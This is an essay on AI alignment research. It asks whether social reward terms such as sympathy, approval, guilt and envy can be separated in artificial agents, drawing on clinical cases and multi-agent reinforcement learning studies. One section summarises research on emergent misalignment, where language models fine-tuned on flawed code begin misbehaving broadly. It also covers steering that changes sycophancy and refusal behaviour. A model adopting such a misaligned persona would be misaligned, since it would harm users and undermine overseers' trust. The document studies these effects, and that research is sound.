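The experiment does not show that a machine has to be vulnerable to be kind. Every agent had its own energy level to protect, so Yoshida and Man had no invulnerable agent for comparison. The partner's need was also written into D as a separate term, and a programmer could give that term to a machine with no needs.

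### Why behaviour does not reveal the reward

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. They face the same problem as a clinician who tries to infer a drive from behaviour, and they can state it exactly: many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour.

Behaviour shows only how large rewards are relative to each other. If a man steps over an injured stranger to pick up a $100 bill, he may value the money at 1 and the stranger's relief at 0.1, or the money at 10 and the relief at 1. A clinician might see too little concern in the first case and too much greed in the second, but the man would make the same choices in both, because multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change them.

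Some rewards do not affect behaviour. Suppose an agent gets +5 whenever it meets someone and −5 whenever they part. If it starts and ends each day alone, and values later rewards as much as earlier ones, these rewards always cancel out. It will then behave exactly like an agent that is indifferent to company.

A greater difficulty is that behaviour depends on skill as well as reward. Someone who wants to hurt people and is good at it acts just like someone who wants to help and gets every decision backwards. We can't rule out the second description from behaviour alone. We reject it because we assume that people notice roughly what we would notice and choose reasonably well. This assumption works for most people but is less safe with a patient, whose problem may be a failure to notice or to choose well.

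Suppose a man gets $10 each time he presses a button, and each press gives a stranger a painful shock. He presses it on eight trials out of ten. The table gives four explanations, each attributing his behavior to a different kind of fault.

| Fault | Why he presses the button | What should make him stop |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | He notices every shock, but it usually bothers him less than the money pleases him | A much smaller payment |
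| Perception | He notices one shock in five, and refuses whenever he does | A signal that makes every shock obvious |
| Learned values | Experience has taught him to see most strangers as enemies | Getting to know the stranger on good terms |
| Inhibition | He would rather refuse, but usually presses before he can stop himself | A minute's wait before each decision |

Reward and learned values are easy to confuse. In Byrnes's terms, an innate drive produces reward, while a person learns to desire things that have often come just before a reward. Part of the friend-or-enemy setting is also learned, since people who bring good things come to seem like friends. A man with a typical circuit could therefore care about nobody outside his gang because of how outsiders have treated him. To copy him, a designer would have to copy his experiences, because his reward function is typical.

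Faults in inhibition do not appear in the formula. The reward may have the right sign and size, but something between the reward and the action fails. Researchers have offered this as one explanation for why people with Williams syndrome approach strangers.

Changing the situation reveals much more than counting button presses. SM's trouble with fearful faces went away when researchers told her to look at the eyes, so it was mainly a fault of perception. But no single change is decisive. A man who has to wait a minute may refuse because he has mastered his impulse, or because he has had time to worry about what the experimenter thinks of him. A smaller payment might also lead someone whose main problem is impulsiveness to refuse. If only one of the four changes had much effect, and did so on several occasions, three of the explanations would become hard to defend.

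### Williams syndrome and psychopathy as a pair

Williams syndrome seems to reduce intelligence while sparing sociability, and psychopathy seems to do the reverse. Together they look like a double dissociation, which would suggest that a designer could build social drives and intelligence separately.

A double dissociation requires testing both groups on the same two tasks. The comparison between Williams syndrome and psychopathy doesn't meet this requirement, because "sociability" means approaching people when it describes the first and caring about them when it describes the second. These can occur separately, as in a confidence trickster who approaches strangers eagerly but has no concern for them.

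| | Approach to strangers | Concern for others | Average IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams syndrome | Unusually high | Sensitive to others' emotions, but concern is a separate question | 50 to 60 |
| Psychopathy | Not obviously low, since superficial charm counts towards the diagnosis | Low | About 100 in a large sample of prisoners |

If researchers measured social approach in people with Williams syndrome and people with psychopathy, both groups might score well, and the only clear difference would be in intelligence. The contrast has to come from concern for others, so both groups would need to take the same test of it. Many such tests ask people to follow a story or fill in a questionnaire, which would lower the scores of people with an intellectual disability.

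The word "spares" is also misleading. People with Williams syndrome approach strangers more than other people do, so the syndrome changes their sociability rather than sparing it. Byrnes's theory allows for this, because he believes the drive to think about and interact with people depends on a different circuit from sympathy, so someone could have an unusually strong drive and ordinary sympathy.

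If researchers did find a crossover on fair tests, with the Williams group ahead on concern and the psychopathy group ahead on reasoning, it would rule out a single resource that helps with both, but hardly anyone believes there is one. It would also support the claim that intelligence can exist without much concern for others, but psychopathy alone is already good evidence for that.

People with Williams syndrome and people with psychopathy could lie on opposite sides of everyone else because liking differs in one group and gain in the other. Since the formula multiplies both in a single term, the contrast would not show that concern has a reward term of its own. Most people might have a gain of 1 and a liking of 0.1 for a stranger, so that the stranger's smile (f = 0.5) is worth 0.05. If someone with Williams syndrome has the same gain but a liking of 0.9, the smile is worth 0.45. If someone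 with psychopathy has the same liking as most people but a gain of 0.1, it is worth 0.005.

A person with Williams syndrome might approach a hostile stranger because of a high liking for strangers or because they mistake his expression for a friendly one. If the cause is a liking of 0.9, a stranger's distress should be nine times as unpleasant to them as it is to most people. A failure to recognise hostility should not affect how unpleasant they find the distress. Researchers could offer people with Williams syndrome a small treat and see whether they would give it up to make a stranger more comfortable. They could run the same test on people with psychopathy and on people with other intellectual disabilities. The results from the latter group would show how much of the behaviour is due to intellectual disability.

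## Testing separability in the artificial agent

Reward terms are separate in an agent's source code because a programmer wrote them separately. Deleting the line that rewards sympathy leaves the line that rewards approval unchanged. But the motives and habits that the agent learns from those lines may not be separate. In the usual design, the learning program receives only the total reward and uses it to adjust one network that controls everything the agent does. For example, the agent might learn to watch people's faces because it is rewarded for approval, and its sympathy might then depend on that habit.

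Engineers can test separability by training many copies of the same agent with different reward functions and comparing what the copies do, an experiment that no clinic could run.

### Four versions of one agent

Testing two reward terms requires four versions of the agent: one with both terms, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with neither. The table gives hypothetical scores out of 100 on a test of helping.

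| | Approval term | No approval term |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy term | 80 | 40 |
| No sympathy term | 30 | 20 |

Compared with the agent that has neither term, sympathy alone adds 20 points and approval alone adds 10. If the effects simply added up, the agent with both would score 50. It scores 80, and the extra 30 points are the interaction:

80 − 40 − 30 + 20 = 30.

Sympathy therefore contributes 20 points without approval and 50 points with it. An engineer who only removed one term at a time from the complete agent would find losses of 50 and 40, which add up to 90, although the loss from removing both is only 60. Research on patients usually resembles this incomplete experiment, because clinicians rarely find someone who has lost exactly the two capacities that other patients have lost separately.

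The size of an interaction depends on the scale. If the agent with both terms had scored 60, the interaction would be 10 points on an additive scale. But sympathy would double the score with or without approval, so there would be no interaction on a ratio scale. The actual score of 80 is higher than either adding or multiplying the effects predicts. An interaction that changes direction depends even less on the scale. If sympathy raised helping when approval was present and lowered it when approval was absent, no rescaling that kept the scores in the same order could remove the interaction.

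Deleting a term also makes the agent's remaining rewards relatively more important. An agent without sympathy might help less only because its own food now makes up more of its total reward. As a control, engineers could replace the sympathy term with one of similar size that is unrelated to other people.

### Removing a term before or after training

Removing a term before training shows how an agent develops without that drive, while removing it after training shows whether what the agent has learned still depends on it.

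Deleting a reward term does nothing if the agent has stopped learning, because reward affects such an agent only through learning. Engineers therefore have to keep training the agent after the deletion. Suppose they delete sympathy from the agent that scored 80. If its score gradually falls to 30, its helping depended on continued sympathy reward. If it stays near 80 after long training, approval can maintain a habit that approval alone would not have produced. Byrnes's idea of including spite only during training assumes that a temporary reward can have this kind of lasting effect.

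An agent that consults its drives at every choice will change immediately. *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) repeated Yoshida and Man's comparison of seeing a partner's need with being affected by it, using a small planner with hand-written rules. The planner predicts its internal state after each possible series of actions, and its partner's distress counts towards its own with a weight λ. In the simplest task, it has one piece of food, which it eats if λ is below about 0.91 and passes to its partner if λ is higher.

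In a second task, the planner had to fetch the food and carry it along a corridor. Switching off the link to the partner's distress ended all helping, while a sham lesion changed nothing. Feeding the planner false information about the partner's energy also ended all helping, so a fault in perception again looked the same as a missing drive. Switching off the link removed helping very cleanly, but the planner had learned nothing, so it had no habits that could persist without the drive.

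The strength of a term matters as well as its presence. In the corridor, a λ of 0.25 was enough to produce helping when moving and staying alive used little energy. When they required more energy, no value up to 1 produced helping, and an engineer who tested only those conditions would have concluded that the link had no effect. Byrnes makes a similar point about sympathy in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. A very weak sympathy reward would have no effect and an extremely strong one would overwhelm everything else, so a useful setting should lie somewhere between, but he does not know where. A test that compares only full strength with absence could miss that setting.

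Whether learned cooperation survives a change of reward also depends on the learning method. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) altered the size of agents' rewards while they were learning to cooperate. Two methods, DRIVE and MATE, had both done well under constant rewards, but only DRIVE agents recovered from drops in performance under the most disruptive changes.

Another approach is to protect concern for others from later learning. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, trained a "child" network to reproduce a "mother" network's judgements of which actions harm someone. A veto then blocks harmful actions, whatever their reward. When further learning changes the child's internal representations, the program accepts the change only if it can still recover the old judgements from them. Protected networks caused no avoidable harm in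 486 test episodes.

Balogh's guarantees apply to a tiny world that 27 roles describe completely, and they require a correct model of what each action leads to. The child's concern also stays separate from its other motives because Balogh designed a barrier between them. An ordinary reward term has no such barrier, so this result gives no reason to expect sympathy learned from reward to stay separate.

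### Guilt, envy and altruism as reward terms

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took two social reward terms from behavioural economics. One penalises an agent for having more than others, a crude form of guilt. The other penalises it for having less, a crude form of envy. An agent's reward becomes

u = r − α × (others' average lead over it) − β × (its average lead over others),

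where r is its ordinary reward and each lead counts as zero if it is negative. The researchers got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose one agent has recently collected 6 apples and four others have 2 each. Guilt costs the rich agent 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, and envy costs each poor agent 5 × 1 = 5, because only one of the four others is ahead of it.

Groups of five agents played two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted river. In Harvest, apples grow back only if the agents leave enough of them unpicked. Agents in both games can fine each other.

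Guilt, but not envy, improved cooperation in Cleanup, where two of the five agents did a lot of cleaning. In Harvest, envy helped much more than guilt, even when only one of the five agents was envious, because that agent fined the others for picking too much.

The two terms produced something like a double dissociation, and they are separate in the code. But neither term represents cleaning or restraint. Cleaning the river reduces guilt directly by giving other agents more apples, while envy works through fines in Harvest. Someone who saw only the scores could easily mislabel both terms.

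Envy in Harvest also seemed to work better when measured by apples eaten than by total reward, because envious agents made the apples last but the group lost much of the benefit to fines. Delaying the guilt or envy penalty removed its benefit. The main comparisons gave agents one term or neither, so they cannot show how guilt and envy interact.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, put altruism and fairness into one formula:

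u = (ax^ρ + (1 − a)y^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where x is the agent's own reward and y is its partner's. A lower a makes the agent more altruistic, and a lower ρ makes it dislike inequality more. If a is 0.5, rewards of 9 and 1 are worth 5 to the agent when ρ is 1, but only 4 when ρ is 0.5. An equal split of 5 and 5 is worth 5 in both cases.

The researchers trained ten pairs of agents on a hard version of Cleanup, each pair from a different random seed. Both agents cleaned regularly in nine of the ten pairs, compared with two of ten when agents had guilt and envy terms instead. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise about 0.5% of the time. In the normal version of the game, six and three of the ten pairs did so, a gap that would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

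Wei and colleagues then varied one setting at a time. More altruism increased total cleaning, while more fairness divided the cleaning more evenly but hardly changed the total. Each setting therefore came close to having a separate effect, as a designer would hope. But extreme altruism made both work and rewards much less equal, and in Harvest fairness had little effect over most of its range.

The formula also cannot represent fairness without altruism. If a is 1, u equals x whatever the value of ρ, so removing altruism removes fairness too. The researchers would have needed a different formula to fill all four cells of the table.

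Yoshida and Man tested four versions of the agent, but one of the two factors they varied was what the agent could see, not a reward term. They also tested an open field where both agents could move, except when an occasional accident immobilized one until the other fed it. Again, the agent helped only when its partner's need affected its own reward.

Most experiments of this kind give an agent direct access to other agents' rewards or internal states, which it could not observe in the real world. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), each agent learned to predict its own reward and used the same model to estimate the rewards of others. This was enough for cooperation in three games, although in one of them agents that received the true rewards did better. The method requires the same event to be equally rewarding for every agent. That was true in the games, but it probably would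 not be true for a machine that judged people's pleasure by its own.

### Seeds, environments and outcome measures

Agents trained with identical reward functions can turn out differently because training usually starts from random weights. In a cooking game used in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), agents with the best reward function averaged 168.0 points, while a version without one module averaged 101.9. Two of that version's runs earned almost nothing. If there were five runs, as in another of the paper's tests, the other three averaged about 170. The module would then affect how often training succeeds rather than how well successful agents cook. The overall average would hide this, just as a group average can hide two kinds of patient.

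The same paper shows that a reward term's effect depends on who receives the reward. When both chefs shared the credit for useful steps, they learned to cooperate. When only the chef who took the step got the credit, the team's score fell to 0.4, although the terms and the total credit were the same. Only one chef could supply ingredients, and without a share of the later rewards it largely stopped doing so.

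A single outcome measure can also mislead. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) retrained a tool-using language model with each of five reward terms set to zero in turn. Without the term for the quality of the details it gave to tools, the model lost 4.2 points on one benchmark but improved on another. In a social experiment, deleting approval might similarly reduce both flattery and helpfulness, and a test of flattery alone would miss the loss of helpfulness.

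Some researchers add reward terms one by one, which takes fewer experiments than testing every combination. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) did this with a currency-trading agent. The agent's results got worse at the second version, recovered over the next three, slipped at the sixth and were best at the seventh. The terms' effects were evidently not simply additive, but adding terms in a fixed order cannot show whether the last one would have helped without the others.

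*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) tested a reward term for getting the parts of an answer right and another for its structure, separately and together. Using both worked best, and the structure term also seemed to improve the parts. So a reward term can affect more than it directly scores, even without social drives.

Including or removing each of n terms gives 2ⁿ versions, so five terms, ten seeds and three environments would require 960 training runs. For comparison, *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) trained more than 500 agents to study a few reward terms for simulated arm movements, and each run could take 12 to 72 hours.

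For an agent as capable as the one Byrnes imagines, danger would be a greater obstacle to testing than cost, because the version with neither sympathy nor approval is the ruthless agent he wants to avoid building. Engineers would have to do most of the testing on weaker agents, without knowing whether the results would hold for stronger ones.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a language model can change much more than it targets. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned models, which means they trained finished models further on a narrow set of examples, in this case computer code with security flaws. The models then began to behave badly in situations that had nothing to do with code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of this broad misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers presented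 the same code as material for a security course. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause it.

That paper traces the effect to a persona, a sort of character that the model could already represent before fine-tuning. Harmful examples from four unrelated fields used the same small subspace of the model's activity. When the researchers kept activity out of this subspace throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. When they added the persona to a model that had never had the harmful training, misalignment rose to as much as 45.4%. Removing the subspace from the weight updates barely helped, leaving misalignment at 26.6%, and editing the weights after training did not remove the disposition.

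The researchers both prevented the effect and produced it, which is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. Two other papers provide further evidence. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three of the five attention heads most closely associated with misalignment were in the same places in every fine-tuned model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment was uneven across questions, and they could predict from a model's activity before fine-tuning which questions it would later answer badly.

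The effect may be less robust than it first appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it was very sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After correcting for length, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign models.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still treats the cause as an open question. It notes that scores for the same answers can change substantially with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual score does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Its benchmark measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and compares each harmful fine-tune with a harmless one. Researchers studying patients must likewise rule out general impairment before claiming a selective one.

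### Adjusting one trait at a time

If a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's activity, engineers can try to strengthen or weaken it by adding or subtracting that direction. This method, called steering, works like a slider for each trait, provided that moving one slider does not move the others.

The evidence so far is mixed. *PERSONA* (2026) made a model more nervous and found that it also became more careless. The side effect was 18% as large as the main effect, which may be tolerable for a chatbot's style but less so for a trait that affects safety. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) reviews conflicting results from other groups. One found that traits could be combined when their directions were nearly at right angles, but another found that the directions for the Big Five personality traits depend on one another.

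*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) argues that a model's traits are not like sliders that can each be adjusted separately. When researchers steered two traits at once, the traits interfered with each other only if both were easy to steer. Traits that the model showed by default stayed stable. Whether a trait can be adjusted separately may therefore depend on which other trait is being adjusted and how training has shaped both.

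Steering during fine-tuning has side effects too. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) used training data that raised the share of answers showing the targeted traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. Steering throughout that training only partly suppressed the traits, and it also seemed to affect the models' refusal of harmful requests. This mostly made the models safer, but not when the target was sycophancy in a Llama model. Each result came from a single run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

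### From language models to a brain-like agent

These findings are only indirect evidence about the agent Byrnes has in mind. A language model first learns to imitate an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of characters whose bad traits occur together. Harmful fine-tuning can then make it adopt a whole character. Byrnes's agent would learn continually from a reward function and plan with a model of the world. He suggests letting it watch many videos of people, so it would probably learn about such characters too, but it would not have been trained to continue their words as its own.

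The particular cause of emergent misalignment may therefore not carry over, but a more general risk does. If an agent uses the same internal representations for many purposes, learning in one area can change it in another. Byrnes does not assume that his reward terms will have separate effects. He finds the consequences of approval harder to work out than those of sympathy, and those of both together "harder still".

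The small game-playing agents are closer to his design in that they learn from reward. But Hughes's agents and Yoshida and Man's agents do not plan with a model of the world, and Sanyal's planner does not learn. A better test would train all four versions of an agent that both learns and plans, then remove terms while the agent continued to learn.

### Clinical cases as hypotheses, tests and existence proofs

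Clinical cases can suggest what to look for in the four versions. In the comments on *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, a reader asked Byrnes why sociopaths often seek dominance or prestige if their approval reward is weak. Byrnes replied that the drive for prestige comes mainly from approval and is very weak in one central type of sociopath, while the drive for dominance comes mainly from something else.

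Engineers could test this by giving all four versions a separate reward for dominance. If Byrnes is right, the versions without the approval reward should still try to dominate others but not seek admiration for its own sake. They might seek it as a means to other rewards, so the test would need situations where admiration brings no other benefit.

Studies of people also supply behavioural tests. SM recognised fear once researchers told her to look at the eyes. Engineers could run a similar test by telling an unhelpful agent exactly how its partner is doing. If the agent then starts to help, its main problem was perception. Williams syndrome is a reason to score an agent's tendency to approach others separately from its concern for them.

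Hughes and colleagues adapted a game in which people decide how much money to share with a stranger. Their agents sat in separate rooms and could press buttons to move or remove apples. Ordinary agents never pressed the buttons. Agents with the guilt term gave away their own apples, and agents with the envy term removed a richer player's apples even though they gained nothing. These simple games distinguished the two terms more directly than Cleanup and Harvest did.

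Testing artificial agents could also help clinicians. Engineers know which term they removed from an agent, so they can check how often a set of tests identifies it correctly. If the tests often misclassify an agent that cannot perceive distress as one that does not care about it, clinicians should be wary of using similar tests to draw that distinction in patients.

Finally, a patient can prove that a particular combination of abilities is possible. For example, some capable people have little concern for others. So if engineers found that every agent they trained without sympathy was incompetent, they should suspect their training method before concluding that intelligence requires sympathy.
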